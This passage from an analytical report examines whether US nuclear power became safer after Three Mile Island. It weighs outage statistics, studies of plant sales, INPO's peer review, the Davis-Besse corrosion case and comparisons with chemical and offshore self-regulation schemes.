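The record is therefore good evidence against a rate much higher than one in 1,500 per reactor-year. But the NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000, and the commissioners' 1985 estimate implied about one in 3,000. A clean record is only about three times as likely under the benchmark as under the commissioners' estimate, so someone who began by believing the commissioners has little reason to change their mind. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the benchmark, the industry would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, which would take ninety-five reactors about another 270 years.

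Comparing the periods before and after the accident doesn't help much either. Assuming US reactors had run for about 450 reactor-years by March 1979, a single accident would have about a one in eleven chance of falling in that period, and not in the much longer one since, even if the risk had never changed. This is suggestive, but most statisticians would want stronger evidence. The comparison is also biased in favor of the reforms, because the later period begins just after the accident that prompted them.

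INPO's own effect would be even harder to see. If INPO had halved the meltdown rate from one in 5,000 to one in 10,000, it would have prevented about half a meltdown on average so far. Without INPO, the industry would still have had a 41 percent chance of no meltdowns over the same period.

These calculations assume that all reactors are alike and that the risk is constant, which is certainly wrong. More realistic assumptions would change the numbers, but there would still be too few accidents to show whether plants became safer. Answering that question requires looking at smaller, more frequent events.

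### The routine measures

The shutdown and radiation figures below come from the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. The output figures come from Reliabilityweb, which took them from the industry's trade association.

| Measure | Change | Why it says little about meltdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns | About 530 in 1985, and roughly a tenth as many in 2007 | Nearly all end harmlessly |
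| Workers' radiation dose | By about 2007, one-sixth of the 1985 level | It depends largely on how plants organise maintenance |
| Capacity factor | 48 percent in 1971, and an average of 90 percent in the decade to about 2011 | A plant can raise it by postponing an inspection |

In 1985 a typical reactor shut down unexpectedly about five times. By 2007 this happened about once every two years. Capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year, also rose. The reforms after 1979 can't account for the whole rise, because it is measured from 1971, when the industry was young and had few plants.

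The NRC also counts significant events, meaning those it judges most serious for safety. It reported sixteen for 1993, or about one for every seven reactors. This measure is closer to what people worry about, but it depends on which events the NRC judges significant and on what companies report.

Accident precursors are the closest thing to a direct measure of plant safety. The NRC calculates how likely a real event was to end in core damage, given what had already failed. It counts the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. This method uses near misses, which are much more common than accidents. But the calculation relies on a model of how the plant can fail, and real events have sometimes unfolded in ways that the plant's model left out.

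A core melts when several things fail together, and some of them can be faulty for years without anyone noticing. POGO reported in 1996 that eighty reactors still relied on a fire barrier material that could burn. The NRC and the industry both knew this. The defect would not have affected shutdowns, doses or output unless there was a fire.

### Unplanned outages after the accident

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) is the most careful comparison of plants before and after the accident. It examines unplanned outages, more than 70 percent of which began with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the reactor. A scram at high power puts extreme stress on equipment, which can cause something else to break, and it tests the safety systems, which may fail. Fewer unplanned outages should therefore mean fewer chances for a small fault to grow into an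 accident.

Simple counts of outages can mislead because a plant that spends half the year shut for repairs has fewer opportunities to break down. The risk of an outage also changes over time. It is higher after a long repair, usually falls during the first days of a run, and rises again if the run goes on for a long time. David and colleagues therefore studied 5,349 runs, each lasting from a restart to the next outage. The runs covered 1976 to 1991 and came from 47 reactors, all those above a modest size in commercial operation before 1976.

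Their statistical model, a Cox proportional hazards model, estimates the risk that a reactor which is still running will have an unplanned outage at a given moment:

*risk at time t = common curve(t) × factor for that plant and period × adjustments for recent maintenance*

The common curve describes how risk changes during a run at any plant. The factor for each plant and period shows how much more or less prone to outages that plant was than others in the same position. The model counted a run that ended in a planned outage, such as refuelling, as having lasted at least that long without a failure.

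| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run | 26 days | 33 days | 53 days |
| Average risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | – | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.46 to 0.56 |
| Share of all outages due to operator error | 9.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |

The risk had thus nearly halved by the late 1980s. It fell by a statistically significant amount at 27 of the 47 reactors and rose significantly at none. The two reactors at Peach Bottom, whose management INPO complained about for years, had the third and fourth highest risks of the 47 in 1986–91. Estimates for single reactors are imprecise, but these two agree with INPO's judgement of the plant.

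David and colleagues think it implausible that companies had merely set their equipment to tolerate larger faults before shutting down, because the NRC was watching more closely and from 1984 required companies to report every time a safety system had to act. Better instruments did let some plants avoid false alarms, which the researchers count as a real gain because an unnecessary scram is itself a hazard.

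A more serious problem is that ranking plants by this measure in early 1979 would have given no reason to worry about Three Mile Island. Three Mile Island 1, the twin of the reactor that melted, had the lowest risk of an unplanned outage in 1976–79, at a quarter of the average. It had the same valve flaw as its twin, but the flaw had not led to frequent shutdowns.

### Plant sales and competition

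Later studies relied on a change in plant ownership. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. According to a 1996 POGO report, Shirley Ann Jackson, then chair of the NRC, had warned in April of that year that competition might push companies to cut spending until safety suffered.

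The new owners got more electricity from their plants. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associate deregulation and the accompanying mergers with a 10 percent rise in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) replicated the finding that reactors produced more after they were sold. The extra electricity came to more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, but it could have come from either better maintenance or rushed maintenance.

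Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied safety directly using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at plants that utilities sold with the change over the same years at plants they kept. If, for example, shutdowns fell by three a year at the sold plants and by two at the others, the estimated effect of a sale would be one fewer shutdown a year. This method removes industry-wide trends, as long as the two groups would have changed in the same way without the sales.

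She found that plants that were sold had fewer unplanned shutdowns and fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and lower radiation doses for workers. The estimates were imprecise because such events are infrequent, but their direction was the same under several specifications. She argues that a company selling at market prices loses a lot of money whenever its reactor is shut down, so it has good reason to prevent incidents that cause shutdowns. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers.

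The estimated improvement became much smaller when Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008. This heavy dependence on two years is a reason to doubt that management really improved.

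Even so, both studies found that safety did not visibly deteriorate after the sales, contrary to Jackson's fears, though a study with so few events could miss a modest deterioration. Hausman cautions that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Owners don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe, and the owner of a plant about to close for good may not think repairs are worth paying for.

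None of this tests whether INPO works, because the plants that changed hands and the plants that didn't were all members.

### Dividing the credit

INPO's effect on safety is hard to isolate because several changes happened at once. According to David and colleagues, every US utility that was running or building a reactor had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members to compare with members. The NRC was rewriting its rules at the same time, and Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, describe a sudden and lasting increase in safety regulation after the accident. State commissions also became more reluctant to let utilities recover their operating costs from customers. A utility that improved its maintenance in 1983 may have been responding to any of these changes.

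The causes of improvement overlap closely in training. The industry had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988. Over the decade to 1989, the number of people working in training grew eightfold, while the number of reactors grew by only two-thirds. INPO's accreditation and the NRC's simulator tests both pushed companies to expand training, so nobody can say which organisation was responsible for the growth.

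Experience may also explain the improvement, since staff learn a plant's quirks and engineers replace the parts that keep failing. David and colleagues have a good argument that it was not the whole explanation. Plants usually improve quickly at first and more slowly later, but these plants' average risk fell by 20 percent from the first period to the second and by a further 36 percent from the second to the third, when most were in or near their second decade. The larger, later drop is consistent with reforms that took years to carry out.

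Their other argument is weaker. Risk fell most at the plants where it had initially been highest, which is where one would expect INPO and the NRC to concentrate. But unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nobody does anything. David and colleagues reply that if luck were the explanation, the plants with unusually good results should have got worse, and they did not. But if every plant had improved, those that had also been lucky in the 1970s would have seemed not to change. By the study's own estimates, average risk fell by more than a third at the fifteen best reactors and by more than half at the fifteen worst, leaving out one that did not run in 1986–91. So the improvement was fairly general, which is also what better rules or greater experience would produce.

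The missing reactor, Browns Ferry 1, illustrates another problem. When a bad plant stops running, the industry's average improves even if no other plant changes. Suppose nine reactors each have one unplanned shutdown a year and a tenth has six. The average is 1.5. If the tenth closes, the average falls by a third, to 1. David and colleagues largely avoided this problem by following the same plants, but industry-wide figures such as the NRC's don't. Mergers may also have helped by putting plants under companies with more experience, and Davis and Wolfram's main estimate combines the effects of mergers and deregulation.

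Some separate evidence suggests that the regulator's scrutiny made plants safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licence reviews took 10 percent longer went on to have about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events a month, even after many statistical controls. However, reactors that waited longer may also have differed in ways the controls missed, such as having more time to learn from other plants' mistakes.

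To isolate INPO's contribution, a researcher would need plants that faced the same NRC rules at the same time but that INPO treated differently. Accreditation came close to providing this, because INPO accredited training programmes plant by plant from 1983. A researcher could compare operator errors at accredited plants with errors at plants still waiting for accreditation. The best plants may have applied first, so the researcher would need to check that errors in the two groups had followed similar trends before accreditation.

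INPO could run a better test by randomly choosing which ordinary plants get a large inspection team instead of the usual small one. The difference in later problems would show what the extra inspectors achieved. A less intrusive option would be to let outside researchers use old ratings to check whether plants improved faster after a bad one. INPO keeps the ratings secret, so its own staff are best placed to show that it works.

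### Davis-Besse in 2002

The corroded reactor lid found at Davis-Besse in 2002 is the strongest reason not to be complacent about any of these figures. An incident at the same plant in 1977 had been the unheeded warning before Three Mile Island. By 2002, both INPO and the reformed NRC had overseen the plant for more than twenty years.

Reactors of this type use boric acid in their cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks out and the acid becomes concentrated, it corrodes ordinary steel. The lid of the reactor vessel was about six and a half inches of ordinary steel over a thin stainless steel lining, with dozens of control rod tubes passing through it. One tube cracked and leaked slowly. Over several years, the acid ate through the ordinary steel at one spot, leaving only the lining to hold back water at more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure.

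The hazard was already known in 1988, when the NRC asked companies to set up programmes for finding such leaks and dealing with the acid. Davis-Besse had a programme, but its staff didn't follow it properly. During the refuelling shutdown in 2000 they found rust-coloured deposits on the lid and cleaned off only some of them before restarting the reactor. Rust particles also clogged the filters of radiation monitors inside the containment building, and staff repeatedly changed the filters without finding out where the rust came from. For years, managers had put off a plan to cut larger openings in the structure above the lid, which would have made the lid much easier to inspect and clean.

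The NRC had its own chance in 2001, after dangerous cracks were found in similar tubes at the Oconee plant. If such a tube broke off, it would leave a hole in the reactor vessel. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but accepted a compromise date of 16 February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that staff had agreed to the delay in large part to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

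FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how thorough its past inspections of the lid had been, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. But the NRC could have done better despite being misled, because its inspectors knew of several of the symptoms, including the clogged filters, and did not connect them with the lid.

Workers found the cavity in early March, while repairing one of the cracked tubes. In its precursor analysis, the NRC later estimated the chance that the plant's condition would have led to core damage at about six in a thousand, well above the threshold for a significant precursor. The plant stayed shut for two years.

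INPO evaluated plants about every two years, so its teams must have visited while the corrosion was under way, yet the leak continued. Because INPO's reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator noticed the deposits or how INPO rated the plant. Either experienced people from other plants missed the kind of slow decline that peer review is supposed to catch, or they saw it and INPO failed to get the company to act, as it had failed to do at Peach Bottom.

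The usual measures didn't reveal the problem, since a slow leak doesn't shut a reactor down. The plant's capacity factor even improved with every week that FirstEnergy postponed the inspection. The same thing had happened at Three Mile Island 1, where a low number of unplanned outages had looked like a sign of safety.

INPO responded by addressing managers' attitudes more explicitly. After making recommendations to every plant and special visits about leaks, it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2004. Reliabilityweb quotes INPO as wanting an organisation's values to be "modeled by its leaders and internalized by its members". The NRC later drafted a similar statement.

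The statement of principles addressed the right fault. Davis-Besse had the necessary procedures, and its staff had seen the rust but had grown used to it. However, a statement of principles can't make an evaluator notice such a habit, especially if the evaluator's own plant shares it. Inspecting the reactor lids was a more concrete remedy, because inspectors can check bare metal for leaks whatever the staff's attitudes are. After 2002 the NRC ordered plants of this type to do these checks regularly.

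## Why it lasted when other industries' self-regulation was weak

INPO has inspected nuclear plants for more than forty-six years, but lasting this long is weak evidence that a scheme works. The US chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, has also lasted for decades, yet in its early years its members cut their pollution no faster than other companies. Bowen (2019) describes growing evidence that industry-led schemes often fail to solve the problems they were designed for. So the reasons utilities kept paying for INPO may differ from the reasons its inspections had any effect.

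### Rees's explanation

Rees's explanation starts with the companies' shared fate. INPO's founding chairman told him that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Barnett and King quote the remark from Rees's book in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. An executive who believes this has a reason to care how a company in another state runs its reactor, and to let that company ask about his own.

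Fear of another accident fades, so it can't be the whole explanation. Rees also describes an "industrial morality", standards that people in the industry come to regard as right whether or not anyone is checking. Under such standards, a supervisor who stops a job because a reading looks odd expects colleagues to approve, even if the plant loses a day's output. Rees saw the beginnings of this morality in the Kemeny commission's report. According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, he grouped most of the report's recommendations under management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience and professionalism.

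Pressure from other members keeps these standards from becoming a formality. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that chief executives had to attend the meeting on INPO's evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants had to explain their problems and plans to the others. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, called INPO "80 percent more serious" than any other organisation he was involved with. He said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. Morris was praising a body his company belonged to, but peer pressure could plausibly make executives pay closer attention to their plants.

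Rees developed the argument with the Australian legal scholar Neil Gunningham in 1997. They argued that economists had overlooked self-regulation because they study individuals more than groups, and that theorists of regulation had dismissed it too early. But they also gave a role to outside pressure, the state and third parties, rather than assuming that companies would behave well if left alone.

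Rees's original argument rests on one industry where self-regulation seemed to succeed, so almost anything distinctive about that industry could be the reason. Industrial morality is especially hard to test because observers usually infer it from the good conduct it is supposed to explain.

### A numerical example

Suppose, using invented figures, that fifty companies each run one plant. Any of them can save $2 million a year by skimping on maintenance, which raises the yearly chance of a serious accident at its plant by 0.1 percentage points. An accident anywhere costs every company $100 million, because the public turns against the industry and the regulator imposes new rules.

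One company's shortcut costs each of the fifty companies an average of $100,000 a year, or $5 million in total. The company that takes the shortcut saves $2 million and bears only $100,000 of that cost. The table shows that company's average yearly gain or loss, compared with a world in which every company is careful.

| | The other 49 are careful | The other 49 cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| This company is careful | 0 | −$4.9 million |
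| This company cuts corners | +$1.9 million | −$3 million |

The company is $1.9 million better off cutting corners, whatever the others do. But if all fifty companies cut corners, each loses $3 million a year. Knowing that they share a fate doesn't change the incentive, because every figure in the table already accounts for that shared fate.

An accident would also wreck the company's own plant. If that cost a further $1 billion, the shortcut would cost the company another $1 million a year on average and would still be profitable. The company would have a financial reason to avoid the shortcut only if losing the plant cost more than $1.9 billion, and an executive who thinks an accident can't happen at his plant won't make that calculation. A bigger company has more reason to be careful. If it owned twenty of the fifty plants and lost $100 million at each, a shortcut at any one of them would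 cost it an average of $2 million a year, as much as the shortcut would save.

Now suppose that inspectors have a one in four chance each year of catching the shortcut, and that being caught costs the company $10 million. The expected penalty is $2.5 million a year, which is more than the shortcut saves. INPO can't fine anyone, but the shutdown at Peach Bottom cost about $125 million per reactor, so if being caught carried an 8 percent chance of a similar shutdown, the expected cost would be $10 million. If companies assessed themselves instead, and the chance of being caught fell to one in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed $190 million to deter the shortcut.

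This calculation assumes that the company knows it is cutting corners. When INPO began its visits, top executives often didn't know, and telling them may have done more good than any threat. The companies must also agree to pay for the inspectors. Each would gain up to $3 million a year if inspections kept everyone careful, but each would prefer the others to pay. Membership therefore has to be hard to refuse, and INPO's was because it was linked to NEIL's insurance.

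### Rival explanations

Several features of the electricity business could explain INPO's survival without any help from morality or peer pressure.

| Explanation | How it would help | Difficulty within the nuclear industry |
|---|---|---|
| No competition for customers | Companies lose nothing by sharing what they know | INPO survived after many reactors began selling at market prices |
| Costs passed on in regulated prices | Customers, not owners, pay for the extra care | The same |
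| Few and similar companies | They can watch one another and use the same lessons | The industry was just as small before 1979 and shared little |
| Navy culture | Staff were already used to strict standards and inspection | The crew at Three Mile Island came from the navy |
| Insurance | Bad plants risk losing their cover | The insurer relies on INPO to find the bad plants |
| Better reliability | Careful maintenance pays for itself | Plants can run well for years with a dangerous hidden fault |
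| Fear of the regulator | INPO looks better than stricter rules | The NRC's threat has varied, but every operator has stayed |

The plant sales that began in the late 1990s are a fairly good test of the first two explanations, and the new owners stayed in INPO. But competition between reactors is mild. Electricity is the same whoever makes it, and a plant doesn't lose customers by telling another plant how it fixed a pump. A company whose advantage lies in its technical secrets could lose customers by sharing them.

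Insurance isn't enough on its own either. Trout points out that being insured normally makes people less careful, and that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. One way insurers can prevent losses is by monitoring the people they insure. NEIL used INPO's evaluations for this, which gave INPO leverage over utilities and made the insurance less likely to encourage carelessness.

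Better reliability is the best explanation of why executives kept paying for INPO. The extra output shows up in each year's accounts, whereas avoided accidents don't. But this means INPO could keep its members' support even if it became worse at finding dangers that don't interrupt production, such as the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

David Victor, a political scientist who sits on INPO's advisory board, gives more weight to the regulator. He wrote in the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that companies in self-regulating industries, including finance and aviation, act less from altruism than from fear of disaster and of harsher government rules. The Nation gives some of the credit to the industry's opponents. To fight plants such as Diablo Canyon and Seabrook credibly, activists had to learn to diagnose each plant's faults and master the law. They probably made the public harder to reassure, though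 the magazine's suggestion that they created the industry's safety culture is doubtful.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a shared fate too. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands. US polls showed most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled realising that his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer for someone else's accident. In 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

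The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but it chose the target and how to meet it. It graded its own progress each year and its chief executive signed the result, with no outside check required. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

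King and Lenox used the reports of toxic releases that US factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, estimated what a plant of a given size and product type would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more. They could then compare a small paint factory with other small paint factories, and see whether members' plants improved faster than others.

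Companies with relatively dirty plants were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so the industry could truthfully advertise great progress even though its programme had not visibly caused it.

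Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) later estimated that Responsible Care members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants of non-members. Yet the same economists' *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that membership reduced accidents. Its main method put the reduction at 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69.3 percent. A simpler method, matching members' plants with similar ones, gave 0.66 per 100, or about 15 percent of the same starting rate. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both methods suggest that Responsible Care reduced accidents.

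These findings can be reconciled. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers have good reason to use the codes' advice on preventing one, whereas pollution mostly harms people outside the company. Advice may be enough where safety pays for itself, but companies need more than advice to take measures that cost them money.

Barnett and King show how companies can lose less value from one another's accidents without becoming any safer. For 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000, they compared how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days with the movement expected from the market as a whole. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care it cost them about 1.1 percent, and after Responsible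 Care began the loss was negligible. The loss shrank because accidents at members' plants no longer hurt the rest of the industry as much. Barnett and King think the likely reason is communication. Members had given thousands of plant tours, their association had spent millions on advertising, and companies helped one another respond when something went wrong.

In the numerical example, suppose the fifty companies use publicity to reduce what an accident costs each of them from $100 million to $20 million. If they all cut corners, each now loses only $1 million a year and still saves $2 million. They no longer need inspectors to protect them from one another, although the people living near the plants are in as much danger as before. King, quoted in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, worried that such bodies "may gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators".

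King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with INPO. They noted that INPO had fewer members, that regulation had softened competition among them, and that the NRC could punish a company that took advantage of the rest. They suggested that self-regulation needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders". One reason is that competition law often limits how far rival companies can punish each other.

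Checking alone does not seem to be enough. From 2005, Responsible Care required third-party certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. An auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without noticing that its operators ignore it. INPO's practice of watching people work should help catch this.

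### WANO and Fukushima

WANO, the international peer-review body, has more than 130 member companies, which run over 460 reactors. Its members have a common technology and a strong sense of shared fate, but they answer to many national regulators, so no single agency can back WANO the way the NRC backed INPO at Peach Bottom.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had already undergone peer reviews by WANO and others, which its report on the accident lists among its earlier efforts. Japan later shut all its reactors for a time, and Germany decided to close its own sooner than planned. Operators had been right that an accident at one company could harm the others, but recognizing this had not protected them.

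WANO's response suggests that its reviews had neglected emergency preparedness, severe accident management, fuel stored on site and the fundamentals of plant design, all of which it lists among the twelve projects it gave its members. Peter Prozesky, its chief executive, wrote in *Safety seven years on* that WANO had learned it must help to limit the damage from accidents as well as prevent them, and had widened its peer reviews to cover emergency plans. Reviewers who watch how a crew runs a plant may never ask whether the sea could flood it, especially if their own plants rely on similar assumptions. TEPCO may also have ignored good advice. WANO doesn't normally publish its reviews, so outsiders can't easily tell which failure mattered more.

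Peer review can still catch problems that regulation misses or even causes. Managers at Japan's Ohi plant put so much effort into meeting the rules introduced after Fukushima that other work suffered. WANO's *Peer Review* reports that a team in 2015 found weaknesses in how the plant managed safety during shutdowns and in staff performance. WANO chose this example to advertise its reviews, but it is believable because an inspector who checked only compliance with the new rules would have been satisfied.

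### An INPO for offshore drilling

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. President Obama's commission of inquiry invited INPO officials to a meeting that August. In its January 2011 report, the commission recommended that the oil industry set up a safety institute like INPO. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, the commission wanted the institute as "an important supplement to government oversight". The commission also called for a new federal agency to enforce offshore safety.

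The commission doubted that the American Petroleum Institute (API), which already wrote many of the industry's standards, could be trusted with safety. The API was also the industry's main lobbyist. According to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*, the commission found that the API had spent years fighting rules that other countries already had, such as a requirement that companies have a formal safety management system. INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute.

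The API rejected the idea of a shared fate. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) quotes an API director accusing the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" because of a single incident. Utility executives had concluded from a single incident in 1979 that they did share a fate. Some oil executives had considered the idea before. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989, an Amoco executive complained that his company would "have to live with the sins of our brothers", but no offshore equivalent of INPO followed. Large oil companies also had wells on land and in other countries, so they had less to lose from an accident in the Gulf than a utility whose main asset was a reactor.

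In March 2011 the industry created a Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside the API. McIntyre (2011), in *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry*, was sceptical. The API answered such doubts by saying that its separately funded standards and certification arm would run the programme, and that outside bodies regularly audited that arm. This gives some protection but does not remove the conflict that worried the commission.

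The Center's early work also depended on the government. It helped develop the safety management systems that companies now needed to get a drilling permit. Companies had resisted these systems in the United States while working under similar ones in Canada and the North Sea. Donald Boesch, a former commissioner, credited the spill with letting such ideas move forward, according to Scientific American's *Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts*. The former commissioners were impressed enough to give the industry a C+, but that grade measured effort soon after the spill and is weak evidence of whether the Center prevented accidents.

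### The conditions that survive

Comparing these four schemes can show which conditions were present where self-regulation seemed to work and missing where it didn't, but the industries differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. In the table, "supported" means that at least one comparison or well-documented episode favours the condition over an obvious alternative.

| Condition | Evidence | Standing |
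|---|---|---|
| Executives believe that another company's accident will hurt them | INPO, WANO and Responsible Care all began this way | Supported as a reason to start, but not enough to make members improve |
| Knowledgeable outsiders regularly watch the work | INPO does this. Responsible Care began with self-assessment, and later certification had no clear effect on accidents | Supported, but not enough alone |
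| Someone outside the group can impose a serious penalty | Peach Bottom changed its leadership only after the NRC closed it. Responsible Care had expelled nobody by 2000 | Supported |
| Publicity can't easily remove the threat to the industry | Chemical companies reduced the harm from one another's accidents without reducing pollution faster | Plausible |
| The body that checks safety doesn't also lobby | INPO is separate from the industry's lobbyists, while the chemical and offshore schemes were not | Plausible |
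| Members lose little by sharing what they know | Reactor operators don't win customers from each other with technical secrets | Plausible |
| Members are few and similar | INPO has far fewer members than the chemical industry has companies | Plausible |
| Safety work also saves money | Reactors became more reliable, and Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution | Plausible, mainly as a reason for members to stay |
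| Companies need membership to get insurance | NEIL requires it | Plausible, mainly as a reason for members to stay |

The table does not include navy culture or regulated prices. Navy officers may have helped INPO start quickly, but WANO recruited members in many countries whose operators had never served on a nuclear submarine. Regulated prices made INPO easier to pay for in 1980, but owners who sell power at market prices still pay their INPO dues.

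## What weakens the arrangement: cost pressure, politics and new companies

A company short of money can stay in INPO and still spend less on the work INPO recommends. The NRC is also cutting its inspections, and most of the startups in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor had not joined any INPO programme by April 2026.

### Cost pressure

As Hausman argued, deregulation in the late 1990s gave owners a stronger reason to avoid shutdowns. But it also meant they had to pay for maintenance out of what they earned selling electricity at market prices. Shale gas then drove those prices down sharply, as Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) recount in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history of NRC reform from a group that promotes new energy technology.

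If a 1,000-megawatt reactor runs 90 percent of the time and the price of its electricity falls from $50 to $30 per megawatt-hour, its owner loses about $158 million a year in revenue. INPO spends roughly $1.2 million a year per reactor, so leaving it would recover less than 1 percent of that loss and put the plant's insurance at risk. An owner who needs large savings has to consider cutting bigger expenses, such as staff, spare parts and repairs. The lower price also weakens the incentive Hausman described, because a day's shutdown costs $720,000 in lost sales instead of $1.2 million.

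Cost pressure is more likely to worsen a plant's condition than to make its owner leave INPO. Davis-Besse belonged to INPO throughout the years when its managers put off work on the reactor lid.

INPO has eased some of its demands by using smaller visits between large reviews and renewing training accreditation less often. This saves members money, but members have kept the ratings, event reports and meetings with chief executives.

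INPO tells cost-cutters that its advice pays for itself. Place said that costs fall when plants work together, and Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. This argument is weaker when the expense is maintaining a backup pump that the plant may never need.

Companies also wanted NRC regulation to cost them less. In 1994 several utilities hired the consultants Towers Perrin, who found that the NRC's rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In their survey, 41 percent of plant employees reported retribution for refusing an NRC request. The utilities had an interest in that result, but it gave them evidence to take to Congress.

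### The 1998 budget threat

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on the NRC in July 1998, Joe Colvin, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, said regulatory uncertainty was the industry's top business concern. Senator Domenici threatened Jackson, the NRC's chair, with a budget cut of one third. According to The Nation, he demanded that the NRC go easier on the industry. Longstreth and colleagues say he demanded that it base its oversight on risk and results, which Jackson said it was already working on. Both accounts may be right, since the industry expected such oversight to be less burdensome.

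A year earlier, the NRC had faced the opposite complaint, when Congress's auditors faulted it for tolerating declining performance at some plants. The Reactor Oversight Process partly answered both complaints. The NRC spent two years developing it in consultation with the industry and tested it at eight reactors first. Companies praised it, as did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the NRC. So political pressure need not make a regulator worse, at least when the regulator has time to test the new system. But Congress had also shown that it could make the NRC change course by threatening its funding.

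The industry kept asking for less inspection. According to The Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered*, the NRC's staff proposed several reductions in 2019 after reviewing suggestions from the Nuclear Energy Institute and an internal team. One was to check every three years, instead of every two, how well each plant finds and fixes its own problems. Steny Hoyer, the House majority leader, objected. The commissioners did not make that change until 2026.

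### The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

By the 2020s both parties wanted more nuclear power, and in 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with overwhelming support. The act lowered fees for companies seeking to license advanced reactors and required the NRC to look for improvements in its inspections and adopt a new mission statement. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, commits the NRC to protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Deployment is now part of the NRC's purpose, although the agency is not a promoter of nuclear power as the Atomic Energy Commission was.

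President Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. He accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and told it to revise all its regulations within eighteen months. He also called for a less burdensome Reactor Oversight Process and for staff cuts outside reactor licensing. The NRC must now decide on a new reactor within eighteen months and on a licence renewal within twelve, as POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) explains. If it runs late, it can't charge the applicant for all the extra work. That encourages efficiency, but it also means the NRC bears some of the cost when a difficult safety question delays a decision past the deadline.

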